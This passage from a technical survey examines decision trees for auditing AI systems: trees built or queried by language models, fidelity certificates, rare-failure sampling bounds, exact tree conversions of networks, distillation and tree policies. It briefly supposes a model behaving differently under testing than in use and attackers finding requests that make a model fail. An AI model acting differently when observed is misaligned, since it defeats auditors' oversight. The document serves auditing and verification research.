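A language model can also build a tree that then makes decisions without it. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model uses tools to search for splits, test the tree, prune it and edit its branches. Its trees were more accurate than CART trees and competitive with those of newer non-greedy methods. *FORESTLLM* (2026) is designed for tasks with few labelled examples. The language model proposes each split based on a description of the task, the path so far, some examples and a summary of the features.

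An auditor can read and test a tree written by a language model like any other tree. But it comes with no proof that it is optimal, and it may not meet the requirements in the prompt, whereas a solver enforces its constraints. If a lender asks the language model for a tree that never penalises a higher income, someone still has to check that the finished tree complies.

Results on well-known datasets may also be misleading, because a language model may remember the data. Garnelo and Czarnecki left every example of one label out of the data they showed Claude, then asked it to classify the rows with that label. A method that learns only from the examples it sees would never give the missing label, but Claude recovered it almost perfectly on the well-known iris and breast cancer datasets. A model that remembers a dataset could write a more accurate tree for it than for a lender's private records.

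### Trees whose questions a language model answers

Another kind of hybrid keeps the language model inside the tree. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) links prompts in a tree so that the model's answer to one determines which comes next. This made smaller language models more accurate at classifying text.

*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to 9,892 company founders, 9.9 percent of whom had built a very successful company. GPT-4o mini reads founders' profiles in batches, proposes questions and answers them for each founder. A greedy algorithm then picks the question that lowers the Gini impurity most. Of the founders the trees picked, 37.3 percent had succeeded, compared with 15.7 percent for GPT-4o without a tree. The trees' figure varied from 20 to 51 percent between test runs. All the researchers are affiliated with Vela, a venture capital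 firm. The trees can be 18 questions deep, so even a single path is hard to follow.

The harder problem is that a question in the tree can be too vague to interpret. Suppose the first question in a lender's tree is whether the applicant has missed a payment, and the second is "Is the applicant reliable?", which a language model answers. The tree is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the model answers the second question, which involves nearly all of the judgement. An applicant refused at that question learns only that the model's answer was no. She can't work out the answer herself, as she could with a question about income, or tell what would change it, because the model might be relying on her job history, her neighbourhood or her grammar.

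Such a tree also inherits the instability of the model's answers. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that similar questions worded differently can produce different results, and that the model may invent an answer when a profile lacks the information. If each answer has a 2 percent chance of changing between runs, a path with 18 questions stays the same only about 70 percent of the time (0.98^18). Splitting a decision into questions can also change the result. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that language models' verdicts are inconsistent between applying a set of rules all at once and applying them one by one. A tree of separate questions is therefore a new decision system and may not describe how the model decides when it reads the whole application.

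The design works better when the questions are factual. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, and a language model interprets patients' written replies to each question. The system followed the flowcharts correctly in 99.1 percent of 37,200 tests with simulated conversations. It was less reliable at choosing a flowchart, with the right one among its top three suggestions in 95.3 percent of cases. If the model misreads whether a patient has a fever, the patient can see the mistake and correct it.

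A lender can test the questions it gives a language model by having several employees answer them about the same files. If the employees agree about missed payments but not about reliability, the reliability question needs revising. An auditor can then fit a surrogate tree to the model's answers to that question alone. If the tree shows that the model labels people unreliable mainly when they have changed jobs twice in two years, the lender can ask about job changes directly and use repayment records to check whether they matter.

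## Whether the guarantees reach large general models

Most of the systems discussed so far give one of a few answers about one case. A general-purpose language model can also write long replies or work as an agent, taking many actions in a row, such as searching files and sending messages. What a tree can guarantee about such a model depends on four conditions:

1. The system has only a few possible outputs.
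2. A fixed list of readable features describes every case.
3. The sampled cases match those the system meets in use.
4. Some small tree comes close to the system's behaviour.

A language model that only answers "approve" or "refuse" meets the condition of having few outputs, and a careful auditor can often come close to meeting the other three. All four conditions are in doubt when a model writes open-ended text or carries out long tasks.

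### Few possible outputs

Fidelity is not a useful measure for long text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different replies of 100 words, and a language model rarely produces the same long reply twice. A surrogate with one fixed reply per leaf and a second call to the model itself would therefore both have a fidelity close to zero.

An auditor can give each reply one of a few labels, for example based on whether it gives a customer wrong information about refunds. A tree can then predict the label, and the fresh-sample certificate applies to its predictions. However, the certificate covers the model and the labelling together, so the auditor has to add the share of wrong labels to the certificate's limit. The label also leaves out everything else in the reply.

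If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, a 50-step task has 10^50 possible sequences of actions. If a tree predicts 99 percent of single steps correctly and its errors are independent, it predicts all 50 steps correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

### A fixed list of readable features

A certificate of optimality applies only to trees built from a fixed list of permitted questions. For a loan form, the list can cover everything the system receives. But any property of a text might matter, including the language of the request or a remark in the last line, so a much better tree may use a question that isn't on the list. Constraints have the same weakness, since a solver can't enforce a rule about income unless income is a feature. For an agent, the list would have to keep growing, because each action can depend on everything the agent has read so far.

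Researchers who build trees for agents usually choose the features in advance. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a tree to play the video game Pong using seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of the picture on the screen. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work on readable game-playing programs assumes that a deep learning program has already identified the objects on the screen. The tree's inputs then come from an opaque system, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover that system's mistakes.

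The fresh-sample certificate doesn't depend on the features, because it only compares outputs. If the feature list leaves out something important, the tree will disagree with the system more often, and the certificate will show the higher disagreement.

### Sampled cases that match those met in use

A statistical certificate covers only the mix of cases the auditor sampled, but people find new uses for a general model after its release, and some look for requests that make it misbehave. A model correctly certified to fail on at most 0.1 percent of ordinary requests can still fail on every request an attacker sends.

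Agents add a further difficulty because their actions determine which situations they meet next. Suppose an auditor trains a tree on recordings of a neural network driving a car, then lets the tree drive. After one wrong turn, the tree may be on a road that never appears in the recordings, where the auditor has not measured its fidelity to the network.

Even an accurate fidelity figure can be a poor guide to how well a tree performs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama construct an example that resembles a long corridor. The best policy walks left and then goes down through a door to a prize of, say, 99 points. An imitator that always walks left differs from the best policy only at the door, but it misses the prize and earns nothing. Another always walks right, contradicting the best policy at nearly every step, and finds a prize of more than 98 points at the other end.

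Mistakes also do more damage in longer tasks. Suppose an agent earns one point per step until its first mistake, which ends the task, and it makes a mistake at one step in 1,000. On average, it loses about 5 of the 100 points in a task of 100 steps and about 368 of the 1,000 points in a task of 1,000 steps.

Like repeated calls about the same applicant, the steps within one run are not independent, so 100 runs of 50 steps count as only 100 cases.

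### Rare failures

Some failures are harmful enough to matter even at rates so low that a sample may contain none. If a system fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so after *n* queries without a failure, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

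| Queries without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Even a limit of one failure in a million queries may be too high. A model that answers 100 million requests a day could stay within it and still fail 100 times a day. A single failure in a sample of *n* queries raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would need 4.7 million queries to certify a failure rate of at most one in a million. If the program that checks the replies misses half of all failures, the limit after a test that finds none doubles to 6/*n*.

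For an agent, each query is a whole task. Three million ten-minute tasks would take 57 years if run one after another, although many copies can work at once. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true.

A surrogate tree doesn't reduce the number of queries. A tree with 99.99 percent fidelity can miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests, and an optimal tree would give that failure its own leaf only if the penalty per leaf were at most one in a million. The auditor can instead search for failures with chosen requests. Finding one proves that the model can fail, but an unsuccessful search does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate, because the requests are not a random sample.

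### Rules that need enormous trees

Some simple rules require a large decision tree. The parity of a row of bits, for example, is whether the number of 1s is odd. A program can compute it by adding up the bits, but a tree for 20 bits needs 1,048,576 leaves. If a path reached a leaf after testing only 19 bits, changing the remaining bit would reverse the parity but lead to the same leaf, so the leaf would be wrong for one of the two inputs. Every path must therefore test all 20 bits, which requires a separate leaf for each of the 2^20 possible inputs.

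Accepting some errors hardly helps. If the path to a leaf skips any bit, that leaf is right exactly half the time, so a tree with 1,000 leaves can predict the parity correctly for at most 50.05 percent of inputs. If the leaf penalty is above about one in two million, the optimal tree is a single leaf, which would have a valid certificate of optimality despite predicting no better than chance.

Payment card numbers follow a similar rule, since changing any single digit of a valid number makes it invalid. A tree that recognises valid 16-digit numbers therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 10^15 valid ones.

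No tree small enough to read can represent rules like these, so realizability fails and no algorithm can produce a small tree with a useful PAC guarantee. The fresh-sample certificate remains valid, but it can only confirm that the tree is inaccurate. General models can do arithmetic and run programs, so part of their behaviour surely follows such rules. Other parts, such as refusing requests that mention a certain product, may suit a small tree.

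### Neural networks as exact trees

A model may have no small equivalent tree, but it often has a large one. Aytekin (2022) shows in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* how to convert a neural network into a tree with exactly the same outputs. The conversion is easiest to follow for networks with ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The tree tests whether each neuron's sum is positive. Once the results for all the neurons are known, the network's output is a weighted sum of the original inputs. Each combination of results corresponds to a path through the tree, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the formula for the output.

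Aytekin converted a network that used a close relative of ReLU and had learned to square numbers. The resulting tree had 16 leaves, but many paths had contradictory conditions, such as requiring a number to be below −1.16 but not below 0.32. Removing these paths left five leaves, each with a straight line for part of the range. The tree showed that the network treats positive and negative numbers differently, although a number and its negative have the same square. It also showed that the outermost lines continue forever, so the network becomes inaccurate for large numbers.

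Converting a neural network into a decision tree doesn't work for large networks. A first layer of 64 neurons alone gives the tree up to 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion, which Aytekin calls "already intractable". He suggests removing leaves that no training case reaches, but the tree may then have no answer for a new case.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence formally and describes it as a challenge to find and store all the regions of the input space. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with at least two hidden layers has more than a given number of these regions. So there is no known fast way to find out how small an exact tree could be.

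A network can be much smaller than the equivalent tree because different branches share the same neurons. Jaakkola and Lee point out in *Locally Constant Networks* that *M* neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^*M* leaves, so twenty neurons can replace a tree with more than a million leaves.

Following a single path would not help a reader much either. Each question tests a weighted sum of all the inputs, not one feature such as income, and a network with a million neurons can have a million questions on one path. With smooth activation functions, which lack ReLU's sharp bend, the tree becomes infinitely wide. Aytekin's derivation also doesn't cover attention, the mechanism that most language models use to combine information from different words.

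An exact tree can still help a program check a small network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converted networks for two standard control tasks into trees. For a car that has to climb a hill, checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network, and for a pole balanced on a cart it was up to twice as fast. The network stays in control, and proofs about the tree apply to the network because the two always choose the same action.

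### Extracting a small tree from inside a network

Some networks implicitly compute a small decision tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives the strongest result about recovering such trees. Distillation replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. PAC-distillation offers the same guarantee as PAC learning, but a PAC learner sees only the model's answers for sampled cases, while a distillation algorithm receives the whole model, including its weights.

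Access to the weights matters because finding the hidden tree from queries alone is NP-hard. Boix-Adserà gets around this with an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Let φ(*x*) be the list of all the neurons' activations for an input *x*. For every path that starts at the top of the hidden tree, including those that stop partway, there must be a list of weights *w* such that

*w* · φ(*x*) = 1 if *x* meets every condition on the path, and 0 otherwise

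The weights must also be small, with the length of *w* no greater than a limit τ. If a network had learned the loan tree, one weighted sum of its activations would show whether an applicant had missed a payment, and another would show whether she had both missed a payment and earned more than €3,000.

The algorithm uses these sums to find the tree:

1. It starts with an empty path and adds each possible condition in turn.
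2. For each resulting path, it looks for small weights that fit the equation above and drops the path if it finds none. This test is called a linear probe.
3. It extends the remaining paths by one more condition and tests them again, up to a maximum depth.
4. It uses dynamic programming to combine the paths into the tree that best matches the network.

Boix-Adserà proves that no network can represent too many different paths with small weights, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. If all combinations of yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in quantities such as the number of features, the size of the tree and τ. For other input distributions, it can also grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

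He tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees over 100 yes-or-no features, using five trees for each depth. To save time, the program kept only a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. The table shows the smallest number that recovered all five trees, except at depth five, where it shows the largest number he tried.

| Depth of the hidden tree | Candidates kept per level | Paths tested | Share of all possible paths | Inputs classified correctly |
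|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 97–100% |

With only ten candidates per level, the extracted trees of depth five were right for 69 to 81 percent of inputs.

These results show that the linear representation hypothesis can hold in trained networks, but the networks had learned trees with at most 32 leaves. Boix-Adserà notes that networks also learn functions that no small tree can represent. He considers decision trees "almost certainly insufficient" for a large language model, mainly because such models memorise so much. A tree that names the capital of any country needs nearly 200 leaves for this topic alone, one for each capital. He suggests distilling language models into a large memory combined with a small program.

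His theorem for trees also relies on all four conditions: the network gives yes-or-no answers, the answers are about a fixed list of features, the sample comes from the same distribution as the later cases, and a small tree matches the network exactly. An outside auditor would also need the network's weights, which companies often keep secret.

### Problems that suit other structures

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends this theory to problems for which ordinary trees are too large. One such problem is determining whether a network contains a route of at most two steps from one point to another, such as a trip between two cities with at most one stopover.

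With 20 possible stopover cities, a tree for this question needs at least 2^20 (1,048,576) leaves. Consider the timetables that have no direct flight and, for each stopover city, either the flight in or the flight out, but not both. There are 2^20 of them, and the trip is impossible in every one. If two of them reached the same leaf, there would be a city where one had only the flight in and the other had only the flight out, so the path to that leaf could not have tested either flight. Adding the missing flight for that city to either timetable would then make the trip possible but still lead to the same leaf, which would give the wrong answer.

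Le and Weber distil the source network into a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points. A small decision tree describes how each point updates its state, and the network repeats this update several times. Their algorithm is efficient only if the numbers of points and repetitions are fixed and the tree is shallow. In experiments with six points, a simplified version of the algorithm produced models that were 63 to 91 percent accurate. The source network was always right, but with trees of depth two the distilled model was only 76 percent accurate, even when the program tested every candidate path.

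Another option is to build rules from a language model's internal features, so the auditor doesn't have to list features in advance. J-Miner, described in the previous section, does this for narrow tasks such as spam detection. But even a small tree is unreadable if it uses an internal feature whose meaning the auditor can't determine.

### Trees that replace the network

A tree can support much stronger guarantees when it takes over the task itself, because an auditor can then check the tree and no longer needs to know how closely it matches the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's algorithm, VIPER, trains trees to control games and simulated machines with a neural network as the teacher:

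1. The network performs the task, and VIPER records each situation and the network's action.
2. VIPER trains a CART tree on these records, using situations more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
3. The tree performs the task, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. VIPER adds these records to the data and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best one.

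Letting the tree perform the task makes the training cases match those that arise in use. Giving extra weight to situations where mistakes do more damage addresses the problem in the corridor example, where a single wrong step loses the prize.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers proved or calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a simplified model of the physics |
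| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far each of five situations can change before the tree might act differently |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

Verifying a decision tree that plays simplified Pong exposed a possible failure that testing had missed. The 31-node tree had a perfect average score over 50 games, but that result alone only limits the rate of lost games to about 6 percent. A solver then searched all permitted starting positions and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

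The proof applies only to the tree, not to the network it was trained to imitate. The network didn't lose from that starting position, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would lose from others. The proof also assumes known rules of motion and limits on the ball's speed. The researchers had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove that the tree always wins that game.

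VIPER doesn't guarantee the best tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that other trees can balance size and performance better, but its method requires a complete model of the environment. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) requires only a simulator that always responds in the same way to the same action. Its algorithm runs candidate trees in the simulator and skips those that would behave the same as one it has already run. Suppose a tree tests whether a car's position is at least 1, and the smallest position that passes during the run is 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would change nothing, so the algorithm goes straight to 3.

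Demirović and colleagues tested trees of depth two and three on the pole, the car on the hill and a pendulum, with two possible actions in each task. Average running times ranged from under a second to about 24 minutes. The finished tree is optimal, meaning that no other permitted tree reaches the goal faster or, for the pole, keeps it balanced longer. This guarantee holds only for the chosen thresholds and starting states. The running time grows exponentially with tree size.

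Harder tasks can require much larger trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees for cooperating agents. Each agent's tree uses 50 features and has about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. A program can check trees of this size, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* argues that people can't work through the calculations of deep trees. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when no tree imitates the network well, the resulting tree performs poorly.

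All of these tasks have a short list of numerical features and a simulator or known rules of motion. An assistant that answers emails has neither, so a tree can't do its whole job. A tree could make one narrow decision, such as whether the assistant may send a payment. It could allow only payments below €500 to approved recipients, taking the amount and the recipient's approval status from the bank's records. If every payment has to pass through the tree, an auditor could prove that no payment of €500 or more goes out, whatever the language model writes.
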